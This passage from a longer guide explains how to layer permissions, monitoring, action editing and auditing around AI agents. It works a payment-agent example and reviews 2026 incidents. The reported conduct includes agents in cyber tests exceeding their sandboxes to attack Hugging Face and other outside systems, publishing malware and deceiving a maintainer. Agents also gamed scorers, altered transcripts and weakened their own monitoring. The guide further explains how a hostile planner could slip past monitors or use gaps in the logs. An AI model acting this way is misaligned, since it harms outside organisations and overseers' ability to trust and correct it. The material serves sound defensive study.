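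If the daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can send 300,000 euros just before midnight and another 300,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this. If the company runs two agents, they need a shared limit, or together they can pay out twice as much. Even a well-designed daily limit doesn't cap the total loss, which can grow each day until somebody notices.

The list of payees reduces the likely loss more than the worst case. An honest supplier will usually return an overpayment, but a dishonest one may keep it. The company could therefore add a weekly limit for each payee, such as 10,000 euros. A single dishonest supplier could then receive no more than that each week, though several could still receive the full amount each. Suppliers with larger bills would need an exception.

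These limits all apply only to money the agent pays out. An agent that leaves every bill unpaid stays within them while the company runs up late fees and its suppliers stop delivering. The limits also do not stop the agent from leaking a contract by email or hiding an instruction in the program the finance director runs each month.

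## What do monitoring, action editing and auditing add?

Control measures leave the agent its permissions but have a person or another model judge how it uses them. This overseer can catch harm that no rule describes. For example, someone who reads the payment agent's email before it is sent can notice that it quotes another supplier's prices. A spending cap would not reveal this, and the company can't forbid email because the agent needs it. But an overseer can be wrong, so oversight never gives the guarantee that comes from withholding a permission.

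### Judging permitted actions

A permission check compares a tool call with a rule. If the rule allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to approved suppliers, a payment of 4,800 euros to one of them passes. An overseer can compare the same payment with the invoice, the delivery note and last month's bill, and question why the stationery supplier is charging four times as much. The company could write a rule for this case, but it can't list everything a good accountant might question.

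Specialists in intrusion detection, which searches computer records for signs of misuse, have long used a similar distinction. Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes two strategies. Signature detection looks for patterns already identified as harmful. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual for a particular user, so it may catch abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy. However, an attacker may gradually train the system to treat misconduct as normal.

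A language model can also assess an action's purpose. Anthropic's coding agent passes its riskier actions to a second model, which checks whether the user authorised them. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control, and the second model detected the mismatch.

These judgements depend on knowing what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The invented company would have the same difficulty if a manager told the agent to "sort out the overdue bills" and one was in dispute.

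### When each measure acts

The table separates monitoring before an action from monitoring after it, because only the former can stop the action.

| Measure | When it acts | What the overseer needs | Main cost | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring before the action | Between the proposal and the call | The proposed action and its context | Delay and false alarms | Can prevent it |
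| Monitoring after the action | Minutes or days later | A record of what the agent did | False alarms and reviewers' time | Limits how long it continues |
| Action editing | Between the proposal and the call | The context and a better action | Delay and wrong corrections | Can prevent it |
| Auditing | Usually days later | Complete logs and outside evidence | Expert time for each action examined | Limits how long it continues |

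Monitoring after the fact is easier to introduce because it doesn't slow the agent down. OpenAI used it for its own coding agents in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a model reviewed each session after it ended, looked for behaviour that did not fit the user's intent, and sent suspicious cases to people. Because this review happens after the session, it can only prevent later bad sessions.

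A late alarm prevents less loss when the agent can do damage quickly. With the daily cap of 300,000 euros, the payment agent could send sixty payments of 5,000 euros within minutes. An alarm an hour later would not reduce that day's loss, though it would protect the next day's 300,000 euros. If the company's payment software held all payments until 5 p.m., a review at noon would take place before any money left, but the hold would delay payments by a few hours.

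Action editing can let useful work continue where blocking the action would stop it. For example, if an agent changes the account number on a supplier's payment, an editor can restore the number from the signed contract, and the supplier still gets paid. But if the supplier has changed banks, the edit redirects a correct payment to a closed account. If the agent made 200 payments a day and the editor wrongly changed 1% of them, it would create two new errors a day.

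Some edits are safe even if the editor cannot determine the right action. The editor could save an email as a draft instead of sending it, archive a file instead of deleting it, or hold a payment until the next day. These edits give a person time to decide, but they work less well when the delay itself does harm, as with a bill due that day.

Auditing can also reveal what the agent failed to do. A monitor that reviews proposed payments would not flag a bill the agent leaves unpaid, because there is no proposed payment to review. An auditor who starts from the incoming invoices can find the unpaid ones.

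### The base-rate problem

Monitoring every action produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the agents at a large company take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It then produces:

- 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms;
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Many people would expect a much higher share from a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare harmful actions are.

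Reducing false alarms would help much more than raising the detection rate. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 1%. If it kept its 90% detection rate but raised a false alarm on only 1 in 10,000 harmless actions, the share would rise to 47%.

Axelsson worked through the example of a small computer installation that produced 1,000,000 records a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. No experiments had yet tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson drew on studies of industrial plants such as power stations and paper mills. He expected that most operators would already have lost faith in a system if half its alarms were false.

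More recent figures come from Anthropic, which tested its reviewing model on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and reported false alarms on 0.4% of the harmless ones. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier was measured on only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In the example, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would give 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be real.

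Anthropic used a fast check to flag suspicious actions and a slower one to review them. The second check reduced the share of harmless actions flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A company that fears one disastrous action more than many interruptions might prefer the first check alone.

The work each false alarm creates matters as much as the number of false alarms. If a person needed three minutes to check each of the 10,089 alarms, the company would spend about 500 hours on them. In Anthropic's system, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Retries also give a hostile planner more chances, so after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person, or ends the session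 if no one is available.

The payment agent is an easier case. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its payments is fraudulent. At Anthropic's detection and false-alarm rates, a week of 1,000 payments would produce about five alarms, and roughly one in six would be real. An accountant could check all of them in 15 minutes.

These rates may not hold for a hostile planner, though. Anthropic's 52 cases came from agents that were trying to help and went too far, whereas a hostile planner could choose the actions a monitor is most likely to miss. Even without hostility, performance can vary greatly with the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test by researchers from HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, who wrote 128 scenarios around routine jobs such as restarting a service, many with ambiguous instructions. The system blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions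 (19%) and 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%), so in this test a block gave almost no indication of whether an action was authorised.

Anthropic later strengthened the system with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that supplied simulated attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks differ too much from the ambiguous scenarios for this result to show whether the system would now do better on those scenarios.

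### Waiting for a second alarm

A company can also respond to a pattern of alarms instead of to each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond to alarms, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the detection system useless.

The benefit of waiting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose 1 in 10,000 suppliers is dishonest, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of payments to dishonest suppliers and 1% of payments to honest ones. After one alarm, the chance that a supplier is dishonest is about 0.9%. If the next payment also triggers an alarm, the chance rises to 45%, and after a third alarm in a row to almost 99%.

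This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but an honest supplier with an odd invoice layout might trigger one every month. Waiting also lets the first suspicious actions go through. The company may accept that for a payment of 1,000 euros, but not for the deletion of its accounts.

### How much an audit can find

Auditors avoid a flood of false alarms by examining few actions thoroughly. Suppose an auditor examines each payment with probability p, chosen at random. The chance of skipping one particular bad payment is 1 − p, and the chance of skipping all k bad payments is (1 − p)^k. The auditor therefore finds at least one with probability

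1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, which is ten of the agent's 200 daily payments on average, the result depends heavily on k.

| Bad payments (k) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

If the agent makes one false payment of 1,000 euros each working day, an average of 20 working days will pass before the auditor examines one, and the company will have lost about 20,000 euros. That is much shorter than the median of 12 months for fraud by human insiders. If the agent instead takes the 20,000 euros in four payments of 5,000, there is an 81% chance that the auditor will examine none of them. A lower cap on each payment would force the agent to make more payments to take the same amount, so the auditor would be more likely to examine at least one.

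The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad payment in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chance of exposing an agent that makes twenty bad payments falls from 64% to 56%. The formula further assumes that the planner cannot tell which payments the auditor will choose.

Sampling therefore suits small harms that an agent repeats. It is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible act, such as one bad payment. An auditor who checks 5% of payments has a 5% chance of finding it, and only after it is too late. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking 95% of payments. The company should review every irreversible action before it happens and sample the rest.

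Random audits are also a weak way to check a monitor. In the example with 1,000,000 actions, the monitor misses 10 harmful ones among nearly 990,000 that raised no alarm. A random sample of 10,000 of these would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the harmful ones. The company would learn more by inserting harmless test cases that imitate known kinds of misconduct and counting how many the monitor catches.

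### What the overseer can see

Monitoring and auditing can catch only the harmful actions that are recorded. If the record omits a random tenth of the agent's actions, a monitor that detects 90% of recorded harmful actions will catch only 81% of all harmful actions. If a hostile planner knows which tenth is missing, it can put all its harmful actions there, and neither a monitor nor an auditor sampling from that record will find any.

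Some gaps in review are deliberate. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without review, because checking every edit would slow routine work and the project's version history preserves the changes for later inspection. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means a person has to find any harmful instruction hidden in the code before somebody runs it.

The runtime should write the log where the agent cannot change it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators of a July 2026 incident found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Auditors can rely less on the log by comparing it with evidence the agent never handles, such as the bank's own statement.

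A complete record of actions may not show the planner's purpose, so many monitors also read its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

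Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into ordinary language. It consists of two models trained together. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The pair scores better in training when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

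Lindsey writes that the concern about outputs and written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The translation tool's training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. A description could therefore read well and still mislead, which is a reason not to rely on the tool alone. Reading activations also requires access to the model itself, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

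### Reviewers' time

An alarm protects the company only if somebody can act on it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several automated layers followed by a human response, and states that the purpose of monitoring is to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

People can read only a tiny part of what agents produce. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At three minutes each, reading them would take 24 million hours, or a year's work for about 12,000 people. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, says that having a second language model judge everything is slow and very expensive. It proposes using small detectors that read the model's activations instead. In its tests, these caught some cheating that monitors reading the model's written reasoning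 had missed.

Reviewers also lose attention before they run out of time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. A company should therefore save its reviewers for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its automated check did far better than the average tester.

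### An overseer with different faults

Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent. If the second misses everything that the first does, they still miss 10% together, so the second adds no protection. A planner and its monitor can also fail together for the same reason.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Between pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The three models come from different developers, so buying the monitor from another company does not make it independent of the agent.

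Adding more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote discarded correct answers that only a minority of models gave.

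A company could use those minorities by stopping an action whenever any one of 15 monitors objects, but the false alarms would add up. If each monitor had a 1% false-alarm rate and their false alarms were independent, the panel would stop 14% of harmless actions.

Choosing a monitor also involves a trade-off between skill and independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability increased. A weaker monitor may fail on different cases from the planner, but it will also be less able to interpret the planner's actions.

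People and models make different mistakes, but these overlap more than one might hope. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, although they refused 14% of the commands overall. Many of the commands the check missed evidently looked harmless to people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Reviewers with more time and a stake in the project might have added more.

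All these studies measured honest mistakes, but an overseer might also share a hostile planner's aims, most obviously if it is a copy of the same model. In a milder example, the grading experiment described earlier, Claude models mislabelled another Claude model's refusals far more often when an accurate label would have helped to train those refusals away. Before trusting a monitor, a company can run a similar test by having it judge the same actions while changing only the stated consequences of its verdict.

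## Which layers failed in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked or entered the systems of real organisations several times. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or a government institute has an agent break into a practice target to measure its skill. The useful questions about each incident are what authority the agent held, whether it exceeded or misused that authority, which layer of protection should have stopped it, who noticed, and how long that took.

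### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full skill. It ran each agent in a sandbox that should have isolated it from the internet and from other agents. However, the agents could still install software from a shared package repository that OpenAI hosted internally.

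Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in the repository. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

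Posting messages required only permission to install software, so the agents began by misusing authority they held. They then exceeded it by exploiting flaws in the repository to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed. They used these credentials and further flaws to enter the company's production systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

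OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity overloaded the repository, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, revoked the credential the agents had shared, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early the next day.

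The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July, and its staff found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who similarly said that OpenAI noticed only well after the attack had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

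The alarm of 27 June was accurate, and the responders identified its source. The failure at that point was the decision to let the run continue. Stopping it might not have prevented the break-in, which came from later runs, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to examine the message board before restarting. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the board's significance in early July. This account of the safeguards comes from OpenAI because its agreement with the outside investigators excluded how well the safeguards had worked.

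### The Australian Medicare portal

In an earlier breach, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the breach to 18 June 2026. Access control should have stopped the agent, either at the portal or in the software that sent its requests.

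*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September, at least 75 days after it happened. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay matters even when the damage is small, because a system's owner cannot replace credentials, check its records or warn anyone until it knows about a breach. If the invented company's payment agent got into a supplier's system, the supplier might also depend on the company to report it.

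### Tests with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also ran its July test with the developers' cyber safeguards off, as it often does to measure a model's maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

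In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the agents' actions. The agents misused a connection that AISI had provided for downloading tools, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. Their instructions did not tell them to leave outside systems alone.

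The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents live, which could have raised the alarm sooner. Before that alert, the main protection was the caution of people outside the institute, such as the maintainer.

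Anthropic describes four incidents in its own tests, involving seven runs and four Claude models, in exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions said that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used a credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

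Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic instead found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search had missed some of the relevant records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search later found nothing else as serious.

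### The incidents compared

| Incident | Authority the agents held | Exceeded or misused | Layer that should have stopped them | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Installing software inside a sandbox | Misused, then exceeded | Isolation, and the response to earlier alarms | Hugging Face cut access after 2 days; OpenAI found the link after 9 |
| Medicare portal | A research task | Exceeded | Access control | The government learned of it after at least 75 days |
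| AISI's test | Internet access, granted on purpose | Misused | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring | AISI's general security monitoring, after about 3 days |
| Anthropic's tests | A practice target, with internet access left open by mistake | Exceeded | Isolation | Anthropic, by searching transcripts, after up to about 7 months |

Isolation failed at both developers because of an unintended route. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the package repository linked them to one another and, through its flaws, to the outside. Both barriers therefore failed through one shared service, which is a common-cause failure. The repair in early July closed the flaw that OpenAI knew about, but the agents soon found another. The engineers of Azure SRE Agent also kept finding routes around their own controls.

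Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. These views are compatible because an agent with no route out cannot attack an outside company, but a developer may wrongly believe it has closed every route. A more capable agent is more likely to find one the developer missed.

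AISI's case is a failure of permissions, since the agents used a permitted connection. A list of approved websites would have helped only if it also restricted what the agents could do on each site. The attack on the software project took place on GitHub, which also hosts many legitimate tools, so the network software would have had to let the agents download from it but not post to it. AISI already applied detailed network limits in all its other evaluations.

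Least privilege for an agent's own credentials did not help at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could not control the credentials that strangers had left on the internet. At the invented company, the payment agent might have a restricted login and still do damage with a supplier's password that it found online. The company therefore has to limit which outside systems the agent can reach, as well as what the agent's login allows.

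The Hugging Face incident also provides evidence on how well copies of one model can check one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. These agents had already chosen to use the board, so the figure does not show how an average copy would behave. But appointing one of them to supervise another would have given a company little protection.

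No monitor that judged the agents' actions raised the alarm in time in any of the tests. The alarms at OpenAI and AISI came from general security tools, which detected side effects such as unusual network traffic. The altered transcripts mentioned earlier also came from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These alterations were small and easy to spot, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

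### Safeguards tested and changed afterwards

Both developers later tested whether monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's commercial coding agent also uses a second model to review risky actions. In preliminary experiments, this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

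Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the automatic check in its coding agent would have blocked two. Its newest monitors for reviewing an agent's written reasoning after the event caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Monitors therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the network's record of which systems it contacted.

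These results probably overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because the developers already knew what had happened when they ran the tests. Catching a known incident is easier than noticing an unfamiliar one among millions of harmless runs. Without false-alarm rates for ordinary work, it is also hard to tell how often staff would have had to investigate harmless runs. Even if the monitors had raised an alarm, it would have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

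OpenAI has since changed its response rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could still be too slow for some steps of an attack. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data from the company's systems. The rule would help more if the alarm came earlier, such as when the agents first reached the internet three days before.

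OpenAI is also removing or narrowing outside connections across its research systems. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, so a fault in one layer should not be enough to let an agent out. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is introducing monitors that can block actions during a test, and it will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic has strengthened its test environments and monitoring, and outside partners must meet new requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

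Oversight remained a weak point after the summer. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Newer models also behaved better in tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. A separate test measured how often agents in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), from the news site Help Net Security, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

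A rate of 3.1% is a large improvement, but it would still mean about 31 breaches in 1,000 similar scenarios. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A company would therefore be unwise to relax its sandbox just because a newer model probes it less often.

### Evidence about the agents' aims

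Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to complete their tasks by forbidden means. Many ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its tests. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

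Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which models were rewarded after working around a broken or impossible task, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to falsify records, their target was the automated scorer.

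Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in its incidents. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic later showed the individual results that the agent had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The agent had plainly recognised such signs in only about 1% of cases during the incident.

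In further experiments, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if it had better information. It replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. When told unambiguously that the system was live, it always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

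A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Such instructions therefore become less effective during a long task, whereas a block on the network connection does not.

A planner that wanted to harm outsiders would have had less reason to stop when it learned that its target was real. But *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from AISI's replay of its own incident. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. It is also uncertain what the agent believed during the original incident. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos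 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that GitHub was probably real but apparently concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

None of this proves that the models lacked hostile aims. Investigators inferred motives largely from the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not determine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

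A lasting hostile aim would have to show up across different tasks, including ones that an agent could complete honestly. The incidents provide little evidence of one. AISI did find misconduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misconduct, but the agents in those runs were still trying to complete the exercise.

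The organisations that the agents attacked needed protection whatever the agents' motive. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, but the Medicare agent was doing research when it entered the portal. An agent planning harm may take longer to detect than these agents did. OpenAI's agents overloaded the repository they depended on, and AISI's agents sent unusual traffic across the network. An agent trying to stay unnoticed would have good reason to avoid both.

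## How can the remaining risk be divided between the layers?

A company that gives an agent authority accepts some risk of loss. It can reduce the loss by granting less authority or by noticing misuse sooner, but either choice costs money or slows work. To choose between a tighter spending cap and a faster review, the company has to estimate how much each would save.

### Expected loss

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, uses a simple formula for such estimates. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, defines risk as the likelihood of an attack, times the chance that the protective system fails, times the consequence. A harmful action by an agent has to get past both permissions and oversight, so the chance of failure splits in two:

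expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that permissions allow it × chance that oversight misses it × damage

Suppose the invented company guesses that its planner has a 1% chance of attempting fraud in a given year. The planner's permissions would allow half of all attempts, the monitor would miss 10% of those, and a successful fraud would cost 300,000 euros. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 300,000, or 150 euros a year.

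That apparently negligible risk depends on the 1%, which nobody can check. A planner that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use, so engineers can't estimate the figure by counting, as they can for how often a type of valve sticks. A hostile planner can also wait until the safeguards are weak, so the chance of an attempt depends on the safeguards. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warns that such formulas can be poor guides to where to spend money on protection against terrorist attacks.

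A company that designs for a hostile planner therefore sets the chance of an attempt to one, so that an optimistic guess about the planner can't make a weak safeguard look adequate. The calculation then gives the expected loss if the planner is hostile, which is 15,000 euros in the example.

Hostility affects the other probabilities too. If the permissions block half of the possible frauds, a hostile planner will choose a fraud from the other half, so the probability that the permissions allow its attempt is also 1. That doubles the expected loss to 30,000 euros. The 10% miss rate is probably too low as well, because the planner would favour actions that the monitor tends to miss.

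If a company assumes that an attack will be attempted, it can no longer tell how much protection is worth buying, but it can still work out a break-even point. A safeguard that costs 5,000 euros a year and would save 500,000 euros in an attack pays for itself when the yearly chance of an attack is above 1%.

### The worst case

An average of 30,000 euros can conceal a much larger possible loss. The largest loss through payments is easier to calculate because it needs no probabilities:

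maximum loss = the most the agent can pay out in a day × the number of days until somebody stops it

The company's payment software limits the agent's payments to 300,000 euros in any 24 hours. Suppose staff compare every payment with the original order every second day, and need up to one more day to investigate and suspend the agent. A fraud can then last up to three days, so the company can lose at most 900,000 euros.

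Permissions set the rate of loss in this calculation, and oversight sets its duration. The table shows what the company gains by improving either.

| Daily cap | Time until somebody stops the agent | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 euros | 3 days | 900,000 euros |
| 220,000 euros | 3 days | 660,000 euros |
| 300,000 euros | 1 day | 300,000 euros |
| 220,000 euros | 1 day | 220,000 euros |

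The company's normal bills are about 200,000 euros a day, so it cannot lower the cap much below 220,000. Faster oversight saves more here, but its benefit is also limited because the agent can spend a whole day's allowance within minutes. If the owners could survive losing at most 250,000 euros, they would need both the lower cap and a response within a day.

The 900,000 euros is a maximum only if staff recognise every false payment they check. It also leaves out harm outside the payment system, such as a leaked contract.

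A random audit limits the average loss but sets no maximum. If the auditor checks 5% of payments and each can be up to 5,000 euros, the company can lose about 100,000 euros on average before the auditor examines a false one, however fast the agent works. Halving the payment limit or checking twice as many payments would halve that average.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, also include time when they measure a safeguard. They divide the chance of a catastrophe within a fixed period without the safeguard by the chance with it. In their example of a warehouse robot, which used illustrative settings, the safeguards reduced the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds by a factor of only about 1.5. The period matters because a review every two days would score well against a fraud that takes a month but would be useless against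 one that takes a minute.

### Failures that safeguards share

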